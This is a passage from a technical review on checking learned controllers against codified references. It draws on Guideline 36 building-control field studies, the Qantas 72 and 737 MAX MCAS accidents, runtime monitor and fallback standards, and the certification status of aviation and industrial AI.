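*Field Demonstration of ASHRAE Guideline 36 High-Performance Sequences of Operation* (Zhou, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) describes a controls replacement at Champlin Library in Minnesota, a single-storey building of about 790 square metres with one air handler and seven zone terminals. The owner asked a contractor to comply with the guideline's 2018 edition but hired no mechanical engineer, thinking the job was a simple upgrade. Guideline 36 leaves values such as minimum airflows to the designer, so the contractor had to guess them or keep the old ones.

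The guideline's reset typically keeps the supply air between 13 and 18 °C, and the terminals warm it further for rooms that need heat. This depends on the terminals having enough heating capacity, but at Champlin they couldn't add enough heat in winter. The operators therefore kept their old practice of supplying air at up to 32 °C, which contradicts the guideline's intent but keeps the rooms acceptably warm.

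Several of the terminals are cooling-only. Under ordinary cooling logic, such a terminal gives a cold room only its minimum airflow, even when the supply air is warm. ASHRAE's *High-Performance Sequences of Operation for HVAC Systems* (2023) lists a July 2021 addendum to the guideline that lets these terminals heat a room when the supply air is warmer than the room. This condition occurs at Champlin in winter, but the owner had asked for the 2018 text, which predates the clause. The contractor still programmed a heating mode for these terminals, though Zhou and colleagues found its airflow control poorly tuned or ineffective.

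In warm weather the old minimum airflows caused the opposite problem. The reset lowered the supply temperature because it was hot outside, the boiler was off for the season, and the high minimums kept pushing cold air into rooms that didn't need it. Suppose a room gains 1 kW of heat from people and equipment and receives air at 13 °C. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kJ per degree, so with a minimum of 0.2 m³/s the room settles at

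13 + 1 / (1.2 × 0.2) ≈ 17 °C

With a minimum airflow of 0.09 m³/s, the room settles at about 22 °C. The same reset rule can therefore leave a room comfortable or much too cold, depending on that one site value. The owner later hired a consultant to recalculate the minimums.

The contractor also programmed warm-up, cool-down and night setback modes, but they never took effect, and the air handler ran on a fixed schedule. All of these modes could still have passed a bench test or library certification, because both examine the code and not whether anyone enables the modes in the building. With such warm supply air, freeze protection never triggered that winter, so the building's records are no evidence that it works.

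After correction for weather, the library used 2.8 percent more electricity than before (±1.6 points at 80 percent confidence). Gas use appeared to rise 13.7 percent, but the margin was ±20.5 points, so it may have fallen. The electricity figure includes lighting and everything else in the building, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the increase may be unrelated to HVAC. The measurements are good evidence that the expected savings didn't appear, but weak evidence that the new sequences wasted energy.

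At the study's other site, a library in St Paul, an experienced consultant considered Guideline 36 "too complex, doomed to fail" and specified a simpler sequence. Afterwards the return fan used about twice as much energy. It ran through the night at around 1,000 W, five times its daytime power. The project was still unfinished and had faulty valves, so this isn't a fair test of the simpler sequence either, but the system still ran in the wrong mode despite the simpler sequence.

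### Savings in California

Cheng, Singla and Paliaga (2022), in *Demonstrating Scalable Operational Efficiency Through Optimized Controls Sequences and Plug-and-Play Solutions*, report much better results from four Californian buildings:

| Building | Work | Change in whole-building electricity | Change in HVAC energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical offices, Vallejo | New hardware and software | −26% | −60% |
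| Medical offices, Whittier | New hardware and software | −35% | −58% |
| Offices in a data centre, Pleasanton | New software | −17% | −23% |
| College building, San Pablo | New software | −11% | −12% |

The larger savings can't be attributed to the sequences alone. New hardware and overdue repairs probably contributed at Vallejo and Whittier, and the measurements at Whittier and Pleasanton were taken during the pandemic, when fewer people were in the buildings. The clearest evidence of the sequences' own effect is the 11 percent saving at the college building, which opened in 2017 and already had modern controls.

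These projects had the engineering support that Champlin lacked. The lead design engineer ran detailed functional tests and reviewed recorded data, and the commissioning agent helped the contractor write and debug the logic. The team had intended to run seven demonstrations, but one didn't proceed as planned because of difficulties with the designer, the installer and the owner. The savings range of 11 to 35 percent therefore covers only the completed projects.

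A larger collection has a similar bias. In *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues gathered 17 reprogramming projects, mostly in California, with HVAC savings of 2 to 49 percent and a median of 18. The companies and researchers who did the work supplied the figures, which Deshpande and colleagues didn't check independently. They recommend screening a building for faults before installing the guideline, since some faults make it impossible to use and others, such as widespread sensor drift, reduce its savings. Zhou cautions that the two Minnesota sites aren't representative either. The guideline evidently saves energy in many buildings, but anyone using it to judge another controller must first establish that it does so in the building concerned.

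### Clauses still missing

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues wrote that Guideline 36 still had "bugs to fix, gaps to fill". For example, its air-handler sequences covered only cooling with chilled water, so the team had to adapt them for a packaged unit that cools the air directly with refrigerant. In 2026, according to Zhou, working groups were still writing or planning sequences for heat pumps, laboratories, data centres and cold climates. The cold-climate group's list includes freeze protection, heat recovery, building pressure in winter and terminals combined with radiant panels. The St Paul library has radiant heating, so even if the consultant had wanted a matching sequence for that equipment, the guideline had none.

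This kind of gap is dangerous when the remaining clauses look complete. A laboratory may need lower air pressure than the corridor outside so that fumes stay in. If an engineer checks a learned controller only against clauses for offices, the controller can pass by delivering plenty of fresh air at the right temperature, even if it raises the laboratory's pressure enough to push fumes into the corridor.

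Missing conditions also occur inside existing clauses. Until August 2023, the guideline's ventilation logic divided the outdoor air a zone needs by the air it receives from the central unit, without capping the result. If a zone needs 50 litres per second and receives 40, the ratio is

50 / 40 = 1.25

which would require air that is 125 percent outdoor air. The logic then raised the minimum outdoor airflow for the whole air handler to its full design value. The same thing could happen at the start of each working day, before much air was flowing. ASHRAE's addendum caps the ratio at 1, limits it further at the start of occupancy and averages it over five minutes. The error meant too much outdoor air, which wastes energy and in winter brings more freezing air to the coil. The 2021 edition, to which California's energy code refers, predates the correction.

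### One degree of sensor error

A sound clause can also have to work from inaccurate measurements. Huang, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Deployment in the Performance of ASHRAE Guideline 36*, simulated one part of the guideline, the supply-air temperature reset, in a model of Oak Ridge's test building. They tested ideal and poor local loops in the terminals, each with room sensors that were accurate, read 1 °C too high or read 1 °C too low. Across the six cases, annual energy savings ranged from 14 to 36 percent, and the effect on peak power ranged from a 25 percent cut to a 75 percent rise.

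The rules for requests help explain why a small sensor error can matter so much, since it can reverse the direction of control. Yoon, Li and colleagues programmed a version of the rules for the same building, described in *Implementation of ASHRAE Guideline 36 Control Logic* (2022). In that version, a room sends two requests for colder air when it is 2 °C above its cooling setpoint for two minutes, and three when it is 3 °C above. Suppose the setpoint is 22 °C, one room is at 24.5 °C and no other room sends a request. With Huang and colleagues' settings, the reset ignores two requests, so if the sensor is accurate, the supply air becomes 0.1 °C warmer. If the sensor reads 1 °C too high, at 25.5 °C, the room sends a third request and the supply air becomes 0.2 °C colder.

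Energy use was lowest when the sensors read too high. A room that appears to be at its heating setpoint of 20 °C is then at 19 °C, and a colder room needs less heating. The baseline had accurate sensors and warmer rooms, so part of the apparent saving came from colder rooms rather than from the reset. The peak-power results are less certain. Huang and colleagues treat them as qualitative because the simulation's one-minute steps can create artificial oscillations.

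A monitor that reads the same sensors would not flag rooms at 19 °C. A robustness score of at least 1 °C would cover the error, but a room that the controller holds exactly at its setpoint has no such margin.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in all its measurements. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators (ATSB, *In-flight upset*, 2011). The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

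The computers were protecting the aircraft from a stall that wasn't happening. ATSB's interim investigation found that the other two units worked correctly, so the aircraft had enough good data to recognise the false values. The computers had a filter to do this, but the final report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, found that it couldn't handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart from one unit.

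Suppose a simplified filter holds the last good value for 1.2 seconds after a spike and then accepts the next reading. A single spike has no effect, because the reading is normal again when the hold ends. If another spike arrives at that moment, the filter passes it on as a real measurement. A requirement such as "ignore a false value from one unit" therefore also has to cover repeated spikes, and a test with one spike would not reveal this fault.

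The investigators knew of two other flights on which a unit had failed in a similar way without an upset. They never established what had triggered the spikes of false data, but Airbus was still able to redesign the algorithm because it was clear which condition the filter was missing.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was high. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS do this repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

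Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee identified nine contributing factors in its final report. One, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. The two flight computers took turns, and each had access to the other's data, but according to Code7700, a website for pilots, MCAS was not allowed to use the other computer's data. In a statement reported by HeraldNet, the committee's head called the design and certification of MCAS "inadequate" and said the flight manual and crew training hadn't mentioned the system.

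In simplified form, the rule behind MCAS was

□(measured angle of attack > threshold ⇒ nose-down command)

On the Lion Air flight, the software followed this rule while driving the aircraft into the sea. The rule did not require the sensors to agree, and Boeing wrongly assumed that the pilots would recognise and handle a malfunction. A proof that the software followed the rule would have been correct but would not have prevented the crash. The PLC proof has the same limitation, because it treats a stuck level switch as just another input.

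On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the investigation, which again attributed the loss of control to a false reading from one sensor. The crew had no suitable procedure or training for it. According to World of Aviation, Boeing's redesign compares both sensors. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong, so the safe response is to withhold the command. With three, software can take the middle value. Readings of 2°, 2° and 50° have an average of 18° but a median of 2°. The Qantas flight had three units, however, so extra sensors help only if the logic that combines them is sound.

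MCAS was also meant to imitate, by making a new Boeing aircraft handle like an older one that pilots knew, but it introduced a failure that the older aircraft did not have. A neural network trained to copy a trusted sequence can have the same problem, because matching the sequence under normal conditions doesn't mean it will also match when a sensor fails.

### Wrong verdicts on a learned controller

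None of the controllers in these cases was a neural network. The table asks what would have happened if an engineer had used each faulty reference to check one, by imitation or by requirements written from it:

| Reference | Failure | Harmful behaviour that would pass | Safe behaviour that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-air range at Champlin | Wrong assumption about the plant | Keeping supply air at 18 °C while rooms get cold | Supplying air at 32 °C to heat the rooms |
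| Fixed schedule at Champlin | Wrong mode | Starting too late on the coldest mornings | Starting earlier when it is cold |
| Outdoor-air ratio before August 2023 | Missing clause | Bringing in far too much freezing air | Bringing in only the air that zones need |
| Room temperature at Oak Ridge, sensors 1 °C high | Bad sensor data | Holding rooms at 19 °C | None on temperature, but a controller that corrects the error uses more energy |
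| A330 stall protection before the redesign | Bad sensor data and a missing clause | Diving in response to repeated spikes | Ignoring the spikes and flying level |
| Original MCAS | Bad sensor data, a missing clause and a wrong assumption about pilots | Pushing the nose down on one false reading | Waiting when the two sensors disagree |

Using requirements instead of imitation removes some of these errors, but only if the requirements refer to the right quantity. The warm supply air at Champlin would satisfy "Keep occupied rooms at 20 °C or above." Every false spike would still violate "Keep the measured angle of attack below its limit," even if the aircraft flew perfectly.

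A simulator can avoid this problem because it contains both the true state and the sensor readings. The engineer can feed false readings to the learned controller and judge the result by the true angle of attack or room temperature. On a real plant the true state is unavailable, so the monitor needs at least one sensor that the controller doesn't use. Otherwise a single sensor fault can cause errors in both.

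Fallback controllers make shared sensors more dangerous. Suppose a neural network correctly ignores a false angle-of-attack reading and keeps an aircraft level. A monitor that relies on the same reading would wrongly detect an imminent stall and hand the aircraft to the trusted fallback, the stall protection, which would push the nose down and cause an accident. The Simplex proofs described earlier don't exclude this, because they assume that the decision module has the plant's true state.

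### Experience and revision

Defenders of codified references can reply that these failures are exactly why the references are valuable. Engineers found the faults, traced them to particular conditions and corrected them for everyone. The Qantas upset was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, as the final report says in a passage that Australian Aviation quotes. To show with 95 percent confidence that a learned controller's rate of such upsets is no higher than one in 28 million hours, its developers would need about

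3 × 28 million = 84 million hours

without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 21 years.

The same process works in buildings, where less is at stake. During the California demonstrations, Cheng and colleagues revised the return-fan control, which could cause pressure problems and draw in excess outdoor air, and changed alarm rules that were producing too many false alarms. ASHRAE adopted both changes. A programmer can see which lines an addendum alters, whereas a developer who retrains a neural network on a newly discovered fault has to check that its behaviour hasn't changed elsewhere.

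This is a strong argument for starting from an existing reference, since a newly written list of requirements would lack these corrections. But experience covers only the conditions in which people gained it. Decades of flying older 737s provided no experience of MCAS, and offices in California provide little evidence about how a control sequence will perform in a Minnesota winter. A learned controller can also take familiar equipment into unfamiliar states. The 28 million hours are a record of the A330's sensors, software and crews working together, so they don't establish the reliability of a neural network that passes a comparison with the software.

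A reference can also be revised too late. The two 737 MAX crashes were 132 days apart, and the investigators' final report on the first appeared seven months after the second. In buildings the delay is less dangerous but often longer, because an addendum has no effect until someone reprograms the controller.

A reference's addenda and accident reports, unlike its final text, show which situations its writers had overlooked. These situations are useful test cases. An engineer can give a learned flight controller repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart, or one high angle-of-attack reading beside a normal one. For an air handler, the tests could include the first minutes of occupancy with almost no airflow, a hot day with the boiler off, and a cold day on which the terminals can't heat the rooms.

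## What regulators and standards bodies accept as a specification

Engineers who have tested a learned controller against a reference may still need official approval to use it. Aviation has the most detailed documents on getting that approval, which treat codified practice mainly as a possible source of limits or as a fallback.

### Requirements for a monitor and its fallback

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets numbered requirements for an arrangement like the Simplex architecture. It was written for uncrewed aircraft, though parts may suit crewed ones. It applies to any "complex function", meaning one that hasn't gone through aviation's accepted design-assurance processes. A neural network is one example. In the standard's appendix on avoiding collisions with the ground, the complex function is the pilot,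 who is licensed but may be disoriented or unconscious.

The designer surrounds the complex function with four components, each backed by evidence of adequate rigour:

| Component | Task | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Turns raw data into data the other components can trust | Condition all unassured data, for example by rejecting impossible values; check all data for consistency |
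| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the aircraft or both | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state; select exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Passes on the selected command | Take instructions only from the monitor |
| Recovery function | Acts as the fallback | Use only assured data; have an output ready when selected; stay within the bounds |

The designer sets two limits. In the earlier tank example, the "predefined bound" would be the rim at 100 cm, and the trigger threshold would be 90 cm, where the fallback takes over. The level may cross the threshold in ordinary operation, but the arrangement has failed if the level crosses the bound.

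The designer also has to work out where the protection applies. If Rᵢ is the set of conditions in which recovery function i is assured to work, and Mⱼ the set in which monitor j is assured to detect misbehaviour, the coverage is

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Suppose a drone can land itself safely in winds of up to 12 m/s, but its monitor is reliable only up to 10 m/s. The coverage ends at 10 m/s, and the designer must ensure that the system is used only below that wind speed. A better landing routine would not raise this limit unless the monitor was also improved.

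F3269 doesn't supply the bounds. A designer could take them from a control law, for example by using the A330's load-factor limits, but the standard gives bounds from that source no special status. Nor does a control sequence qualify as a recovery function just because it is old and familiar. A certified flight control law comes with evidence of how its developers built and checked it, while a contractor's Guideline 36 program usually doesn't. The designer must also prevent harmful jumps when one controller takes over from another, which rules out a PI loop with a wound-up integral, and must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

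The consistency checks are directly relevant to the 737 MAX accidents because a range check might accept a false angle-of-attack reading, whereas a comparison with the second sensor would expose the disagreement. But the monitor and the recovery function both get their data from the input manager, so an undetected error there can give both false data. F3269 permits several monitors with different methods and inputs, but doesn't require them.

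ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard is voluntary, and according to its introduction, no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions. An FAA employee co-wrote a paper on the revision with Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. This shows that the agency took part in the discussion, but not that it accepts the standard as sufficient.

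### EASA wants evidence about the network too

F3269 presents run-time protection as a possible alternative to proving a design sound in advance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been less willing to accept run-time protection in place of that proof. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, describes EASA's central idea, learning assurance. Learning assurance is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements.

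Certifiers of conventional software trace code back to written requirements and check that the tests exercise all of it. These methods don't work for neural networks. Nobody can trace a network's individual weights to requirements, and because every neuron takes some part in every output, a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing. In its guidance, EASA therefore asks for documented training data, tests on independent data, and a quantified bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new inputs.

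A conventional control law could help here by supplying requirements and training examples. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer must still do this work with the full rigour of the network's assigned assurance level, even if the network is only part of a larger system. A monitor and fallback might conceivably lead the safety assessment to assign a lower level, but the applicant would have to persuade EASA of that.

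Those levels run from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for items with no effect on safety. EASA's initial policy excludes networks at levels A and B. It accepts only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and requires training to be complete before the system enters service. These rules exclude controllers trained by reinforcement learning, as well as any network that would replace an airliner's primary flight control law, even one that copied the law almost perfectly.

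The policy may widen to cover reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. EASA (2026) added both in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published in June and open for comment until 12 August. Concept papers are guidance, however, and the formal rules are still at the proposal stage. According to EASA (2026), the proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA handles applications through special conditions and similar case-by-case agreements. The FAA used special conditions for the A320's new protections in 1988.

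### A neural network that replaced an algorithm

The FAA started from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, sets out principles but no detailed certification rules. Applicants should use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, and should start with low-criticality functions before moving to more critical ones. The FAA also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once installed, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and will approve only learned systems at first. The controllers in the Indiana house and the hotels would count as learning systems because they updated themselves every night.

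One project comes close to using a conventional program as the reference. Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins submitted the training data, a description of the network and its operating conditions, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then approved a document explaining how this evidence could demonstrate compliance. So the agency has accepted a method for certifying a network that does an older algorithm's job. But the function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation.

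In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements. One is precision, or how closely the network's output matches the expected output in its data. If a conventional algorithm produced that data, precision measures how closely the network imitates the algorithm. Others are expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

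An applicant's wording of such a requirement can affect which networks pass. The collision-avoidance networks described earlier matched their tables far less often for turns than for "clear of conflict", so a network that often got the turns wrong could still meet a requirement for 90 percent agreement overall.

### The unfinished joint standard

European and American manufacturers would like to certify a network once, under a standard that both agencies recognise. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been working on one since 2019, designated ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

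The first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D. A separate report, due in June 2027, will examine what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. A developer who trains a flight controller by trial and error in a simulator will therefore have no joint standard to follow for some time, even if ED-324 appears on schedule.

The draft sets out a process that runs from requirements and data through training to installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA would prefer more emphasis on evaluating the finished network. The process includes one comparison between two versions of the network, in which developers must check that it keeps its performance when moved from the training computer to the aircraft's hardware. The reasoning resembles the case for requiring a fallback program to be exactly equivalent to the version its engineers proved correct.

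### Industrial plants keep control and protection apart

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, contains very little on AI. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and one of its tables marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. This entry concerns one technique for handling faults and is not a ban on neural networks. Developers may still use the technique if they justify the choice to their assessor.

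The rules on ordinary control systems are more useful for learned controllers. A plant's owner may leave the control system outside the safety requirements if separate and independent safety systems protect the plant. But the owner then can't claim that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record. This arrangement suits a learned controller well because nobody has to prove anything about its weights.

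It may still place too many demands on the safety system. Suppose a plant can tolerate one accident in 10,000 years, and its control system fails dangerously once every 11.4 years. The safety system may then fail to respond to at most

11.4 / 10,000 ≈ 1 in 880 demands

which falls within SIL 2. If a neural network pushes the plant to its limit once a month instead, the same safety system would allow an accident about every 880 months, or 73 years. The independent layer is sound in both cases, but its designers assumed a controller that would rarely need it.

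ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, directly addresses AI and functional safety. It describes designs that switch from an AI system to a backup and designs in which a supervisor keeps the AI within safe limits. It also allows AI inside a safety function, so it doesn't call for a conventional layer in every case. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them but was still in draft in 2025.

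In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in Australia and elsewhere published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and ask operators to provide human oversight and failsafes that let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. The guidance is voluntary and less specific than IEC 61508 about what the failsafe has to be. The dry-room experiment in Korea, where a fixed program checked every setpoint, took much the same approach.

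Nuclear regulators are more restrictive. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules, expected physics-based models rather than learned ones in roles significant to safety.

### Buildings that must follow Guideline 36

Guideline 36 is voluntary unless a code, an owner or a contract requires it. A code that requires it can also require a specific control method, which is a problem for learned controllers. For example, California's certification procedure for control libraries calls for tests of trim and respond, and has no alternative test for a neural network that chooses the duct pressure directly.

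California lets designers replace prescriptive requirements with a calculation of the whole building's energy use. In principle this suits a learned controller better, because compliance depends on the result, while mandatory requirements such as ventilation still apply. But designers have to do the calculation in approved software, which represents conventional control strategies, and the calculation isn't a procedure for approving a neural network.

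An owner could instead install a certified library and let a learned controller adjust its setpoints, but the certificate would cover only the library. If the controller continually overrode the duct-pressure reset, the certified logic would still be installed but would not determine the duct-pressure setpoint.

### Which documents are binding

Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such systems, write in their abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" learned systems to work under independent checks. Their introduction is more careful. It describes the sources as a mixture of proposals, roadmaps, policy memoranda and research that do not form one certification regime. The documents on aircraft, plants and buildings have a similarly mixed status:

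| Document | Status | Binding? | Possible role of a conventional reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3269 | Active, 2021 edition | No | Fallback; source of bounds |
| EASA concept papers | Issue 02 published, Issue 03 proposed | No | Source of requirements and training data |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed, under review | Not yet | Source of requirements |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No | Existing certification methods come first |
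| FAA agreement on the cruising-altitude function | Approved | For projects that use it | Source of expected outputs |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | No | Source of requirements |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | Where a law or contract requires it | Independent safety system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | No | Backup or supervisor |
| CISA and partners' principles | Published in 2025 | No | Failsafe |
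| California energy code | In force since January 2026 | Yes, with an alternative energy calculation | Method to follow |

The only binding code in the table was written to save energy, and it treats the reference as something to imitate. The safety documents allow more freedom in how a controller computes its commands, but the applicant is expected to supply the requirements.

### Permission to use the text

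An applicant who wants to take those requirements from a published standard may face copyright restrictions. ASTM sells the 21-page F3269 for $104, a small expense for an aircraft developer, but limits on how a buyer may use a standard's text can matter more. The web page for ASHRAE's *Guideline 36* training course carries a notice that prohibits entering content from any ASHRAE publication into any AI tool. It also prohibits using AI to create derivative works without express written permission.

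These rules affect the quickest way to turn a long guideline into checks. Pasting the freeze-protection clause into a language model and asking for a temporal-logic formula breaks the first rule, and the resulting formula may break the second. An engineer can comply with both by buying the guideline, reading the clause and writing the formula without AI. The monitor that evaluates the formula is an ordinary program, so the rules make checking a learned controller slower but don't prevent it.

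In the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's experiment, engineers gave language models short summaries of Guideline 36 clauses, and it's unclear whether such summaries count as "content". It's also unclear whether a neural network trained on the outputs of a Guideline 36 program is a derivative work. US copyright protects the wording of a text but not the method it describes, so a rule such as lowering the pressure by 12 Pa every two minutes is probably free to use. However, a publisher's terms of sale can be stricter than copyright law, so an engineer would be wise to get written permission before building a product that relies on that distinction.

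Like ASHRAE, the Aerospace Industries Association bars users from putting its standards into language models or other AI systems without written permission, and it considers requests case by case (*National Aerospace Standards (NAS) AI Policy*, 2025). EASA's concept papers and the FAA's special conditions are free to read, so anyone can check a requirement drawn from them against its source. To check a requirement drawn from Guideline 36, a reviewer needs a copy of the right edition, as well as ASHRAE's permission if they use a language model for the comparison.
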